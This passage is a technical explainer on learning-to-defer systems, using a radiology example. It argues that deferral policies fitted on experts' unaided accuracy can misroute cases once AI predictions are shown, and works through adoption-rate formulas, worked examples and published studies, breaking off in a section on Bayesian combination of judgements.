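# Why deferral policies fitted on unaided expert accuracy fail once AI advice is displayed

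## How a deferral system decides who answers

In learning to defer, a branch of machine learning, a model answers some cases and passes the others to a person. The field grew out of rejection learning, which dates back to work by C. Chow in 1970. In rejection learning, a classifier withholds its answer when its confidence is too low, without taking into account what happens to the case afterwards. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) credits Madras and colleagues with introducing the newer problem, in which the loss minimised in training includes the human expert's decisions. This matters in practice because a system that uses only the model's confidence will hand over cases that the person also gets wrong and keep cases that the person would have got right.

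A deferral system needs an estimate of how often the expert is right on each kind of case. That estimate nearly always comes from experts who worked without the model, and they may answer differently once they see its prediction.

Suppose a hospital radiology department uses a model to check chest X-rays for pneumonia. *Who Should Predict?* (Mozannar, Lang et al., 2023) also uses this example. The model processes every scan. For some scans its answer goes straight into the record, and the rest go to a radiologist. The model is the classifier, a function f that takes a scan x and returns a diagnosis f(x). The deferral policy r, which most papers call the rejector, determines who gives the final answer. The scan stays with the model when r(x) = 0 and goes to the radiologist when r(x) = 1. The radiologist is the expert, whose answer e may draw on information the model never receives, such as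 the patient's history. The true diagnosis is y, which in medical data is often the consensus of several other radiologists.

### The loss and the optimal rule

In its simplest form the loss counts one unit for every wrong final answer, whoever gave it:

L(f, r) = E[ 1{r(x) = 0} · 1{f(x) ≠ y} + 1{r(x) = 1} · 1{e ≠ y} ]

Here 1{…} equals 1 when the statement in the braces is true and 0 otherwise, and E is the average over scans. The model's mistakes count only on the scans it answers, and the radiologist's only on the scans deferred to her.

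Among scans like x, let c(x) be the probability that the model is right and h(x) the probability that the radiologist is right. The expected error is 1 − c(x) if the policy keeps such a scan for the model and 1 − h(x) if it defers to the radiologist. Because the policy can choose separately for every x, it minimizes total expected error by deferring when h(x) ≥ c(x). Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, prove this and also show that the best classifier picks the most probable label. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, still start from the same loss and the same rule.

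A deferral system compares the model's accuracy with the expert's on each kind of case and assigns the case to whichever is more accurate. Suppose that on hazy scans the model is right 88% of the time and the radiologist 93%, so the system sends those scans to the radiologist. On clear scans the model is right 99% of the time and the radiologist 97%, so the system assigns them to the model, even though the radiologist is more accurate on clear scans than on hazy ones.

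In real departments, the framework can also account for the radiologist's time and any limit on the number of scans she can read. If the time spent reading a scan is valued at k, in the same units as an error, the rule becomes to defer when h(x) − k ≥ c(x). In their chest X-ray experiments, Mozannar and Sontag applied a limit by sorting the test scans by the difference between the deferral score and the model's best score, then cutting the list at the share they wanted. Under a limit, the size of the gap between h(x) and c(x) matters as well as its sign, because only the scans with the largest gaps are deferred.

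The loss contains a single symbol for the expert's answer, and the rule contains a single probability, h(x), that this answer is right. But a radiologist may read the same scan with or without AI. Her unaided accuracy, h0(x), is the probability that she is right on scans like x when no AI is involved. Her assisted accuracy, h1(x), is the probability that she is right on the same scans when advice, meaning the model's prediction or score, is displayed before she gives her final answer. The standard formulation treats these as the same number. Mozannar and Sontag draw the expert's answer from a distribution that depends only on the case and its true label, and Mozannar and colleagues model the human as "a fixed predictor". When h0(x) and h1(x) differ, the rule still holds if h(x) is the expert's accuracy under the conditions of use, but a policy fitted on h0(x) and run with advice displayed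 may send scans to the wrong reader.

### Two ways of fitting the rule

Nobody knows c(x) or h(x) in advance. Each example in the usual training set contains a scan, its true diagnosis, and the answer a radiologist gave.

The older method comes from *The Algorithmic Automation Problem* (2019), by Raghu, Blumer and colleagues, and works in two stages. They first trained a neural network to grade retinal photographs for diabetic eye disease, a task normally done by doctors. They then trained two small auxiliary networks to predict where doctors err and where the grading network errs, ranked the images by the difference, and gave the algorithm those on which it had the greatest advantage. The first auxiliary network was trained on whether the doctors who graded an image disagreed with each other, as a proxy for error. Doctors alone had an error rate of roughly 5.5% and the algorithm alone 4%.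 An optimal division of the images reduced this to about 3.5%, even though doctors were more reliable than the algorithm on only about 5% of images. Part of that gain came from having more doctors grade each remaining image, since they had fewer images to grade overall.

The second method fits the classifier and the deferral policy together. The loss above jumps between 0 and 1, which makes it very hard to minimise directly, so researchers replace it with a smooth substitute called a surrogate loss. Mozannar and Sontag build theirs by treating "defer" as one more class. With K possible diagnoses the network produces K + 1 scores, and a softmax turns them into probabilities p_1, …, p_K and p_defer that add up to one. The loss on a single training case is

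−log p_y − 1{e = y} · log p_defer

The first term is the ordinary cross-entropy loss, which falls as the network puts more probability on the true diagnosis. The second term applies only when the radiologist's recorded answer was correct, and it falls as the network puts more probability on deferring. When her answer was wrong, putting probability on deferring only takes it away from the true diagnosis.

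Averaged over many scans like x, the loss weights −log p_i by the probability that diagnosis i is the true one, and −log p_defer by h(x). These weights add up to 1 + h(x). The loss is smallest when the probabilities are proportional to the weights, so p_defer becomes h(x)/(1 + h(x)) and the largest diagnosis probability becomes c(x)/(1 + h(x)). Both have the same divisor, so comparing them is the same as comparing h(x) with c(x). If c(x) = 0.8 and h(x) = 0.9, the outputs are about 0.42 for the leading diagnosis and 0.47 for deferring, so the scan goes to the radiologist. The loss is consistent in the sense that, with enough data and a flexible enough network, minimising it gives the optimal rule.

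Mozannar and Sontag argue against the two-stage method because its classifier cannot adapt to the expert. If a simple model cannot fit two groups of patients, and the radiologist is already perfect on one of them, the model should be fitted to the other. A classifier trained on its own is fitted to both groups and may fit neither. In 200 simulated trials of this situation, a modified version of their loss, which stops the classifier from fitting the cases the expert gets right, beat the two-stage method by an average of 6.39 percentage points. With the original weighting, the two methods tied. The advantage with scarce data looks more robust. After training on 2,000 images from CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten categories, the joint method reached 70.12% system accuracy and the two-stage method 62.33%.

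Later work made the ranking less clear. Mozannar and colleagues found that the 2020 loss can miss a linear classifier and linear deferral policy that are perfect together, even when such a pair exists. They proposed a new loss, −2 log(p_y + 1{e = y} · p_defer), which lets the network either diagnose correctly or defer without penalty wherever the expert was right. On synthetic data with a perfect solution, the new loss raised test accuracy from 0.891 to 0.979. On real chest X-rays labelled for airspace opacity, it scored 0.913, compared with 0.908 for the 2020 loss and 0.905 for the two-stage method. Mozannar and colleagues still recommend trying the two-stage method first.

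Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, argue against joint training for real deployments. A jointly trained classifier is weakest on exactly the cases it was expected to pass on, so the system performs poorly on those cases when the experts are unavailable. They instead train a classifier and a separate model of expert correctness. The second model can take as input anything else the expert sees, including the classifier's displayed score, so the two-stage method isn't tied to unaided accuracy. Neither are the surrogate losses, where the expert enters only through 1{e = y}, which records whether one answer was right. Each method estimates the expert's accuracy under the conditions in which the recorded answers were given.

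### Where the recorded answers come from

Many of the records come from crowdworkers. CIFAR-10H, a dataset often used in this literature, has labels from fifty crowdworkers for each of the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images. Mozannar and Sontag drew one label at random per image to imitate an average annotator, who was right 95.22% of the time overall, 91.0% on cats and 97.8% on horses. Because these labels covered only part of the data, they trained a second model to predict where the annotator would have erred on the rest. Researchers had originally collected the labels to make image classifiers more robust, not to build deferral systems.

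Clinical records are the closest match to the radiology department. Raghu and colleagues used grades from doctors who looked at each retinal photograph independently. Mozannar and colleagues include chest X-rays labelled by several readers, and they treat the consensus as the correct label and one randomly chosen reader as the expert. This may slightly overstate the expert's accuracy if that reader's label also counted towards the consensus.

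Simulated experts are programs that stand in for people. The usual one for CIFAR-10 is perfect on the first few categories and guesses on the others. For chest X-rays, Mozannar and Sontag simulated an expert who is right with one fixed probability if the scan shows a support device and with an equal or lower one if it does not. They reasoned that a patient with a device may have a history the radiologist knows. Simulated experts like these give the same answers whatever is on the screen, so their assisted and unaided accuracy are equal by construction. The nine fraud analysts simulated by Alves and colleagues are an exception. Their error rates depend on the features of each bank-account application and on the score of the model that flagged it, since analysts in some real systems see that score. But the strength of the score's effect is a parameter set without data on any real analyst's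 behaviour.

Of the seven datasets in the benchmark that Mozannar and colleagues assembled, two have synthetic experts, three have a separate set of human annotations, and two sample one annotator from several. Labels gathered specifically for deferral research have also tended to come from people working without AI advice. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, point out that Keswani, Lease and Kenthapadi paid online workers for new labels to train and test a deferral system, and that those workers saw neither the model's prediction nor whether the model had deferred.

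Many of the datasets contain only unaided expert answers because they were built to establish a ground truth or to compare people with machines, and both purposes call for independent judgements. Joint training also requires the expert's answers before the classifier can be trained, so the expert cannot have seen the finished model's predictions when giving them. A department could show an earlier model or collect a second round of answers after training, but expert labels are expensive and there is often only one round. Raghu and colleagues note that doctors who see the algorithm's prediction may work it into their own answer, which would change their error rate, and that it is hard to model in advance how they would do so. Their main results therefore use independent grades, and they try simple formulas for combining those grades with the algorithm's output in an appendix.

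### Three workflows

Papers on human-AI teams often move between arrangements that call for different comparisons. In the radiology department they would look like this:

| Workflow | What the radiologist sees | Who gives the final answer | Comparison for each scan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deferral, nothing shown | The scan alone | Model or radiologist | h0(x) with c(x) |
| Deferral, prediction shown | The scan and the model's prediction | Model or radiologist | h1(x) with c(x) |
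| Advice on every case, some withheld | The scan, with or without the prediction | Always the radiologist | h1(x) with h0(x) |

The standard training data match silent deferral, where a deferred scan joins the radiologist's list like any other, but the match is imperfect. A radiologist who knows that a model has already removed the easy scans may read the rest with more care or suspicion than she read the mixed set used to produce the labels.

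Once the radiologist sees the model's prediction with the scan, data on her unaided accuracy no longer describe how she works. The change is easy to miss because the policy, the model and the radiologist stay the same and only the screen differs. Showing the prediction also undoes one argument for deferral. Mozannar and colleagues recommend letting either the model or the human answer because people who receive a model's second opinion over-rely on it when it is wrong. Deferral prevents this only if the radiologist doesn't see the opinion. Bondi and colleagues, who study volunteers looking for animals in wildlife photographs, test four displays: nothing, the prediction, a deferral notice (a message that the model has declined to decide), and the notice with the prediction. An expert who sees only the notice has learned something about the scan but received no advice, so her accuracy need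 not equal h0(x) or h1(x).

The third workflow involves no deferral in the strict sense. Mozannar and Sontag distinguish models that decide a subset of cases from models that serve as tools for a human decision-maker, such as the risk scores that judges consult. If the system can hide the prediction of a tool of the second kind, it must choose whether to display it for each scan, and the best policy displays it when h1(x) ≥ h0(x). The model's accuracy matters only through its effect on the radiologist. Even when the model is right more often than she is, hiding its predictions can be better if she tends to accept the wrong ones and overrule the right ones. Unaided labels supply h0(x), but h1(x) requires answers that radiologists gave while seeing the prediction.

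## When a wrong accuracy estimate becomes a wrong routing decision

A deferral policy uses its estimate of the expert's accuracy only to compare it with the model's accuracy, so an error in the estimate doesn't affect the routing unless it changes the result of that comparison. Suppose the policy uses an estimate of 90% for the radiologist's accuracy on hazy scans, but her accuracy is only 84% once she sees the model's prediction. If the model alone is right on 70% of those scans, the hospital gets fewer correct diagnoses than it planned for, but the scans still go to the better reader. Determining when the error also makes the routing wrong requires a formula for assisted accuracy.

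### A formula for assisted accuracy

Take scans of one kind, x. Suppose the radiologist forms her own opinion, sees the model's prediction, and then either keeps her opinion or takes the prediction. If the two agree, the display changes nothing. If they disagree and both are wrong, she will be wrong whichever she picks. The display can change her accuracy only when exactly one of them is right, so two probabilities matter:

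- q_M(x) is the probability that the model is right and the radiologist alone would be wrong.
- q_E(x) is the probability that the model is wrong and the radiologist alone would be right.

Let a_right be her adoption rate when only the model is right, and a_wrong her adoption rate when only she is. She gains a correct answer each time she adopts correct advice and loses one each time she adopts wrong advice, so

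h1(x) = h0(x) + a_right · q_M(x) − a_wrong · q_E(x)

This decomposition is a new, unpublished derivation. It needs only the assumptions above and ordinary probability, and it does not require the radiologist's errors to be independent of the model's. It leaves out any effect of the screen on her own opinion. For example, if a deferral notice makes her look harder at the scan, h0 itself changes before any advice affects her decision.

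Research on reliance has defined similar quantities. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (2024) defines reliance as the probability that a decision-maker chooses the AI's recommendation, given that it differs from the human one, which yields a single adoption rate for all contradicting advice. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) separates correct advice from wrong advice. Its "relative AI-reliance" covers people who start out wrong and receive correct advice, which corresponds to a_right, and its "relative self-reliance" covers people who start out right and receive wrong advice, which corresponds to 1 − a_wrong.

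The most similar published formula comes from Montreuil, Montreuil and colleagues (2026), in *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*. Their system chooses both an expert and the extra information that expert should receive, such as a retrieved passage. To estimate how often an advised expert will err, they take a reference expert who works without advice, estimate the advised expert's error rate separately for cases where the reference expert succeeds and fails, and take the weighted average. If the advised expert errs on 10% of the cases where the reference expert succeeds and 60% of those where the reference expert fails, and the reference expert fails on 20% of cases, the error rate is 0.8 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.2. This version also covers answers that neither the radiologist nor the model would have given alone. Splitting the cases by the model's correctness as well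 rules those answers out, but it adds c(x) to the formula, which the routing comparison needs.

### Equal adoption keeps the order

The model's accuracy and the radiologist's unaided accuracy both include the scans that both get right. The difference between them is therefore c(x) − h0(x) = q_M(x) − q_E(x). If the radiologist adopts correct and wrong advice at the same rate a, the decomposition reduces to

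h1(x) = h0(x) + a · (c(x) − h0(x))

Assisted accuracy then lies between the radiologist's unaided accuracy and the model's. At a = 0 she ignores the advice, and at a = 1 she copies it. Subtracting c(x) from both sides gives

h1(x) − c(x) = (1 − a) · (h0(x) − c(x))

As long as a is below 1, the two differences have the same sign. With h0 = 0.75, c = 0.60 and a = 0.5, assisted accuracy is 0.675. The forecast was too high by 7.5 percentage points, but the radiologist is still the better choice. At a = 1, the two choices are equally accurate because every deferred scan gets the model's answer.

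The result also holds when some mistakes are more harmful than others, as a missed pneumonia is than a false alarm. *The Value of AI Advice* (Wolczynski, Saar-Tsechansky and Wang, 2024) writes the expected loss of an advised expert as a weighted average of the loss from the model's decision and the loss from her own. The weight on the model's loss is the probability that she accepts contradicting advice. If that probability is the same for every contradiction on scans of a given kind, the average lies between the two losses, so the decision-maker with the lower expected loss stays the same when advice is shown.

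Equal adoption has some experimental support. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants received advice from an AI that was right on 75% of trials, in four different presentations. Between the first presentation and the last, the rate of overriding wrong advice fell by 0.88 percentage points for every point that the rate of following correct advice rose. If agreement had risen uniformly, it would have fallen by exactly 1 point. This is evidence about a change between displays, so it doesn't establish that participants adopted correct and wrong advice at equal rates to begin with. The rate of following advice also counts people who would have given the AI's answer anyway.

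The wildlife experiment by Bondi and colleagues, with 198 paid online participants, provides a better test. Seeing the model's prediction raised participants' accuracy by 5.1 points on images the model had right and lowered it by 8.7 points on images it had wrong. Bondi and colleagues attribute this asymmetry to how many answers could change in each direction. Without the prediction, participants were already right on 66.3% of the images the model had right, so correct advice could improve only the other 33.7% of answers. On the images the model had wrong, they were right 50.5% of the time, so wrong advice could spoil that share. Dividing each change in accuracy by the share of answers that could change gives net adoption rates of about 15% for correct advice and 17% for wrong advice. Showing the prediction makes the participants less accurate, but because these rates are so close, it would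 seldom change who should answer.

### A cost of deferral

Equal adoption preserves the order of the two accuracies but shrinks the gap between them, and a policy that charges for the expert's time depends on the gap. If k is again the cost of her time per scan, deferral pays when h1(x) − c(x) ≥ k, which under equal adoption means

h0(x) − c(x) ≥ k / (1 − a)

For the same scans, with h0 = 0.75, c = 0.60 and a = 0.5, suppose the deferral cost k is 0.10. The policy defers because the estimated accuracy gain of 0.15 exceeds k. The real gain is only 0.075, so deferring each scan makes the department 0.025 worse off than leaving it to the model. To justify deferral, the unaided gap between h0 and c would have to be at least 0.20, or 0.50 if the radiologist adopted 80% of contradicting advice.

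With a positive deferral cost and equal adoption, the policy can err only by deferring too often, because any scan on which the model beats the unaided radiologist is one on which it also beats her when she sees its advice. A penalty on automated decisions reverses the error. The loss function used by Mozannar and colleagues allows an extra penalty on either the model's or the radiologist's answers, and the model's might be penalized because an unsupervised diagnosis carries legal risk. The smaller accuracy gap between the model and the advised radiologist then makes deferral worthwhile on scans that the policy would automate.

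Advice can also raise the cost of deferral itself. Wolczynski and colleagues add a penalty for every piece of advice that contradicts the expert, because reconciling the two takes time. If the errors in the example are independent, exactly one of the model and the radiologist is right on 0.15 + 0.30 = 45% of scans, so they contradict each other on at least that share. At a penalty of 0.05 per contradiction, displaying the advice adds at least 0.0225, on average, to the cost of each deferred scan. Unaided labels don't capture this added time because the experts had no advice to reconcile.

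### Unequal adoption

Even without any cost, the better decision-maker can change once the two adoption rates differ. Subtracting c(x) from the general formula gives

h1(x) − c(x) = (1 − a_wrong) · q_E(x) − (1 − a_right) · q_M(x)

The right-hand side is the share of scans on which the radiologist correctly overrides the model, minus the share on which she wrongly overrides it. If she never overrode it, her accuracy would equal the model's, so deferral with advice beats automation only when her correct overrides outnumber her wrong ones. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, participants overrode correct advice on 20.8% of trials and wrong advice on 9.7%. The advised participants were therefore about 11 points less accurate than the AI alone, and we can calculate this difference without knowing how they would have answered unaided.

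The policy fitted on unaided accuracy defers when q_E is at least as large as q_M. The correct rule with advice displayed is to defer when

q_E(x) / q_M(x) ≥ (1 − a_right) / (1 − a_wrong)

The two rules give different routing decisions whenever the ratio on the left falls between 1 and the ratio on the right. This range widens as the difference between the adoption rates grows.

Suppose the radiologist adopts 80% of wrong advice and 40% of correct advice, again with h0 = 0.75 and c = 0.60. If her errors are independent of the model's, q_M = 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.15 and q_E = 0.40 × 0.75 = 0.30. Her assisted accuracy is 0.75 + 0.4 × 0.15 − 0.8 × 0.30 = 0.57. The policy sends her these scans because her unaided accuracy is 15 points higher than the model's, but her assisted accuracy is 3 points lower.

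The opposite error happens when the radiologist is good at telling correct advice from wrong. Let c = 0.80 and h0 = 0.70, so the policy automates. With independent errors, q_M = 0.24 and q_E = 0.14. If she adopts 70% of correct advice and 20% of wrong advice, her assisted accuracy is 0.70 + 0.168 − 0.028 = 0.84. She would beat the model by 4 points if the policy gave her the scans. This error is also harder to notice, because she gives no assisted answers on the scans the model keeps, whereas a department that defers too much can see her disappointing results on the deferred scans.

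| Situation | h0 | c | Correct advice adopted | Wrong advice adopted | h1 | Policy fitted on h0 chooses | Better choice with advice shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal adoption, no cost | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.675 | Radiologist | Radiologist |
| Equal adoption, deferral costs 0.10 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.675 | Radiologist | Model |
| More wrong advice adopted | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.57 | Radiologist | Model |
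| More correct advice adopted | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.84 | Model | Radiologist |

The size of the forecast error doesn't reliably show how much accuracy is lost through routing. In the third row, the policy overestimates the radiologist's accuracy by 18 points, but rerouting the scans to the model would recover only 3 of them, while hiding the prediction would recover all 18. If the department can choose what to display, the policy needs to compare c(x), h0(x) and h1(x). Montreuil and colleagues prove that advice can't raise the lowest achievable cost as long as "no advice" remains an option. In the fourth row, by contrast, the radiologist is worth consulting only if the prediction is displayed.

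The last two rows assume independent errors, but real errors tend to overlap, as they did in the wildlife experiment. When the model and the radiologist fail on the same scans more often than chance would predict, q_M and q_E shrink by the same amount, because the difference between them is fixed at c − h0. Their ratio then moves further from 1, which makes misrouting less likely. In the third row, if the overlap lowers each probability by 0.05, assisted accuracy rises to 0.59 and the model should still read the scans. At a reduction of 0.075 the two tie, and beyond that the radiologist is the better choice again. In the fourth row they tie at 0.08. Routing is therefore most sensitive to unequal adoption when the model and the expert have very different weaknesses, which is also the usual reason for pairing them.

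*Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) provides empirical values for the formula. The study pooled ten datasets containing more than 41,000 human decisions, on tasks from skin cancer diagnosis to deepfake detection. The AI correctly contradicted people in 21% of cases, and they adopted its advice in 34% of those. It incorrectly contradicted them in 13% of cases, and they adopted its advice in 20% of those. By the formula, advice adds 0.34 × 0.21 − 0.20 × 0.13, or about 4.5 percentage points, to human accuracy. People still end up about 3.5 points behind the AI, which started 8 points ahead.

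At these rates, the correct threshold for q_E/q_M is 0.66/0.80, or about 0.83, rather than 1. A policy fitted on unaided accuracy would therefore automate some cases that an advised person would handle slightly better. Without a deferral cost, it would not defer any cases that the model would handle better. The figures are averages over very different tasks, however, and the rates for any one kind of case could differ considerably. They are also approximate, since Berger and colleagues' separate estimates of accuracy with and without advice imply a gain nearer 3 points than 4.5.

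#### Why a single reliance figure is not enough

Many studies report only how often people followed the AI, which does not determine h1. *An Empirical Evaluation of Predicted Outcomes as Explanations in Human-AI Decision-Making* (2022) gives an example in which the AI is right two-thirds of the time and people follow it two-thirds of the time. The team's accuracy can then be anything from 33.3% to 100%, depending on which recommendations people override.

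Measuring the adoption rate only on cases where the advice contradicts the radiologist narrows the range of possible assisted accuracies, but doesn't reduce it to a single value. On the scans with h0 = 0.75 and c = 0.60, a radiologist who adopts 40% of correct advice and 80% of wrong advice has an overall adoption rate of two-thirds. So does one who adopts two-thirds of each, and so does one who adopts all the correct advice and half of the wrong advice. Their assisted accuracies are 0.57, 0.65 and 0.75, respectively. The model, at 0.60, is more accurate than the first radiologist but less accurate than the other two.

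Adoption rates for correct and wrong advice can also be equal at one level of detail and unequal at another. Suppose the radiologist never changes her mind when she feels sure, but takes contradicting advice 60% of the time when she feels unsure, whether the advice is right or wrong. On scans of a given kind, she is sure about half and right on 95% of those. She is right on 55% of the other half. The model is right on 80% of both halves, independently of her. She cannot judge the advice, yet over all these scans she adopts 54% of correct contradicting advice and 22% of wrong contradicting advice, because she is unsure more often when she is wrong. Her accuracy rises from 0.75 to 0.825, which is above the model's. The policy uses only the scan, not her confidence, so it compares her unaided 0.75 with the model's 0.80 and automates. Equal adoption protects the routing only if it holds for each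 kind of case the policy can distinguish.

### Quotas and several experts

The size of the gap matters again under a quota, where the policy defers only the scans with the largest expected gains. A quota can be as low as 1%, the deferral rate Bondi and colleagues settled on when they tuned their thresholds on historical human labels. If experts adopt all contradicting advice at the same rate on every scan, every gain shrinks by the same factor and the ranking of scans doesn't change.

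If a radiologist adopts advice more often on some kinds of scan than on others, the policy's ranking of scans can be wrong even when she treats correct and wrong advice alike. Suppose the model is right on 70% of both hazy scans and scans with a faint lesion. Alone, the radiologist is right on 85% of the hazy scans and 80% of the faint-lesion ones. She has time to read 100 more scans, and the policy assigns her hazy ones because her unaided accuracy predicts 15 more correct diagnoses than the model would give. But hazy scans make her doubt herself, and she adopts 70% of contradicting advice on them, against 20% on faint-lesion scans. As a result, the hazy scans yield only 4.5 more correct diagnoses than the model would give, while 100 faint-lesion scans would have yielded 8 more.

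The same thing happens when a policy chooses between experts. Suppose the model is right on 70% of some kind of scan, Dr A alone on 85% and Dr B alone on 80%. When the model contradicts them, Dr A adopts its advice 80% of the time and Dr B 20%, whether the advice is right or wrong. With the prediction displayed, Dr A is right on 73% and Dr B on 78%. A policy fitted on unaided labels correctly ranks both doctors above the model, but it sends the scans to Dr A when Dr B would now be more accurate.

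Montreuil and colleagues state the general rule for a system that can choose both the expert and the advice. For each expert, the system finds the source of advice with the lowest expected cost, including the option of no advice, and then compares the experts at those costs. An expert who is worse alone can become the best choice if advice helps them enough to outweigh its cost. Unaided labels cannot identify that expert because they reflect what people know but don't measure how well they use advice.

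### Why advice on deferred cases is so often wrong

The policy defers a scan when h0(x) ≥ c(x), which is equivalent to q_E(x) ≥ q_M(x). So on every kind of scan that a well-fitted policy defers without a cost or a quota, the model is wrong at least half the time when exactly one of the model and the radiologist is right. This follows from the deferral rule alone, so it holds even if the model is excellent overall. If h0 = 0.75, c = 0.60 and errors are independent, the model is wrong in two-thirds of such cases.

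A model's accuracy can drop steeply on the cases it defers. Bondi and colleagues' wildlife model was right on 97.8% of the images it kept and 57.7% of those it deferred. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) used an AI to check the accuracy of sentences written by a chatbot and sent its low-confidence cases to people. The AI was right on 87.7% of all 1,918 sentences but only 60.5% of the 280 it passed on. The majority vote of unaided people was right on 71.3% of those 280. A radiologist who judges the model by its overall accuracy will overrate its advice on deferred scans.

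Joint training can widen the drop further, because it leaves the classifier weakest on the cases it is likely to defer. This is harmless while nobody sees the classifier's predictions on those cases. But if a hospital later displays predictions for deferred scans, its experts will see the ones that training did the least to make accurate.

Advice this weak lowers the radiologist's accuracy unless she is selective about adopting it. It improves her accuracy only when a_right · q_M exceeds a_wrong · q_E, which for the scans in the example means adopting correct advice more than twice as often as wrong advice. The rates pooled by Berger and colleagues, 34% and 20%, fall short of that ratio and would lower her accuracy from 0.75 to 0.741. The same adoption rates can therefore help people across a whole caseload but hurt them on the deferred cases.

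However, low model confidence does not guarantee that the expert is more accurate. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks*, compared an AI model with online participants on questions ranging from reading comprehension to detecting deception. The model was right on 68.9% of the test questions and 37.7% of its low-confidence ones, but unaided participants were right on only 28.4% of those low-confidence questions. A policy that defers on low confidence alone can therefore hand over cases where q_M is larger than q_E. If people then adopt even some of the advice, at the same rate whether it is right or wrong, displaying it improves their answers, but the model would still have been more accurate alone.

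### Why consistency theorems and more labels do not help

The surrogate losses used in learning to defer come with a guarantee of consistency, and it is tempting to read that as protection against bad routing. Montreuil and colleagues give a version of the guarantee for standard learning to defer. Call the difference between a policy's expected cost and the lowest achievable cost its decision gap, and the corresponding difference in surrogate loss its surrogate gap. Then

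decision gap ≤ 2 · √(C0 · surrogate gap)

where C0 is an upper limit on the cost of consulting an expert on one case. If C0 is 1 and training brings the surrogate gap down to 0.0001, the policy's expected cost is within 0.02 of the best possible. As the surrogate gap goes to zero, so does the decision gap.

Both gaps are averages over the same population of cases and expert answers. Montreuil and colleagues point out that standard learning to defer treats the information available to each expert as fixed. If the radiologist gave her answers without the model, "the best possible" means the best possible under that condition. The theorem is correct, but even flawless training leads to a policy that is optimal for a radiologist who doesn't see the model's advice.

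On scans with h0 = 0.75 and c = 0.60, the softmax probability of deferring converges to 0.75/1.75, or 0.43, and the probability of the leading diagnosis to 0.60/1.75, or 0.34, so the policy defers. The result changes if the only difference is that the radiologist gives the training answers with AI advice displayed, adopting 40% of correct advice and 80% of wrong advice. The same loss would then converge to 0.57/1.57, or 0.36, for deferral and 0.60/1.57, or 0.38, for the diagnosis, and the policy would assign the scans to the model.

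Collecting more unaided labels makes the accuracy estimate more precise but doesn't correct it. For this kind of scan, the standard error is about 4.3 points with 100 labels and about 0.4 with 10,000, but the estimate settles on 0.75 while assisted accuracy stays at 0.57. As the number of labels grows, the loss from misrouting approaches the average of |h1(x) − c(x)| over all scans, with correctly routed scans counted as zero, so more labels can't remove it. Testing on held-out data doesn't expose the problem either, because the radiologist also gave those answers without AI advice. The test shows that she is right on 75% of the deferred scans, and the department discovers her lower assisted accuracy after installation.

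Mou and colleagues study a different form of the same problem, in which experts' accuracy changes over a working day. The optimal rule compares the model with the expert's accuracy at that moment, so a policy fitted on answers pooled from the whole day can be wrong in both the morning and the afternoon. Their policy uses whether the expert was right on recent deferred cases, so it can adjust to changes that were not in the original labels.

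Collecting answers with the advice displayed would make the surrogate loss converge on h1(x), but only for the model that produced the advice. The standard theory assumes that the expert's answers stay the same while the classifier is trained. Once the radiologist sees the classifier's output, changing the classifier also changes her answers, and the most probable diagnosis is no longer always the best one to show her. Wolczynski and colleagues argue that a less accurate model can give better advice if it is strong where a particular expert is weak. A joint training method that accounted for this would need to predict how she would respond to advice from a model she has not yet seen.

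## How experts combine their own judgement with a displayed prediction

The adoption rates in the last section's examples were assumed. In a real department, they depend on how sure the radiologist is, how reliable she thinks the model is, and how she combines the two. Probability theory gives a correct way to combine them, and the experiments mostly show how people depart from it.

### The Bayesian benchmark

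Suppose half the scans in a department show pneumonia. The radiologist, reading one of them alone, puts the probability of pneumonia at 70%, and the model displays 20%. The log-odds of a probability p is log(p / (1 − p)), which is zero at 50%, positive above it and negative below it. Suppose also that the two judgements are conditionally independent: among patients with pneumonia, knowing the radiologist's judgement tells you nothing more about the model's, and the same holds among patients without it. Bayes' theorem then tells her to add the two log-odds:

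log-odds(combined) = log-odds(own) + log-odds(model)

Here the sum is 0.85 − 1.39 = −0.54, or a probability of 37%. She should change her answer to "no pneumonia", but with less confidence than the model.

Both judgements already include the base rate, so unless pneumonia appears on 50% of scans, she has to subtract the base rate's log-odds once to avoid counting it twice. With pneumonia on 10% of scans, the sum becomes 0.85 − 1.39 + 2.20 = 1.66, or 84%. The same displayed 20% now raises her estimate because it is twice the base rate.

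Many systems show only a diagnosis. If the two possible diagnoses are equally likely beforehand and the model is equally accurate on both, then under the benchmark an expert whom the model contradicts takes its answer when its accuracy on such scans is higher than her confidence in her own. The radiologist from the last section is right on 95% of the half of her scans she feels sure about and 55% of the other half. If the model is right on 80% of both halves, she keeps her answer whenever she is sure and takes the model's whenever she is not. She adopts 90% of correct contradicting advice and 37% of wrong contradicting advice, and her accuracy is 87.5%, compared with 75% alone and 80% for the model.

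Even this ideal reader follows the model on more than a third of the scans that it gets wrong and she would have got right alone. Any sensible use of an imperfect model therefore produces some overreliance, in the sense of following such wrong advice, so overreliance doesn't show that she reasoned badly.

A Bayesian expert with correct beliefs is never less accurate than her own judgement or the displayed prediction alone, since she could always ignore one of them. If all experts were like this, a deferral policy fitted on unaided accuracy could err only by automating scans that the advised expert would have read better. It could defer too many scans to experts only if some of them had incorrect beliefs or did not update as Bayesians.

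### Weights on the two judgements

One way to describe the departures is to put a weight on each term. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, the current version of a working paper first issued in 2023, use a form that goes back to work by Grether in 1980:

log-odds(combined) = d · log-odds(own) + b · evidence(model)

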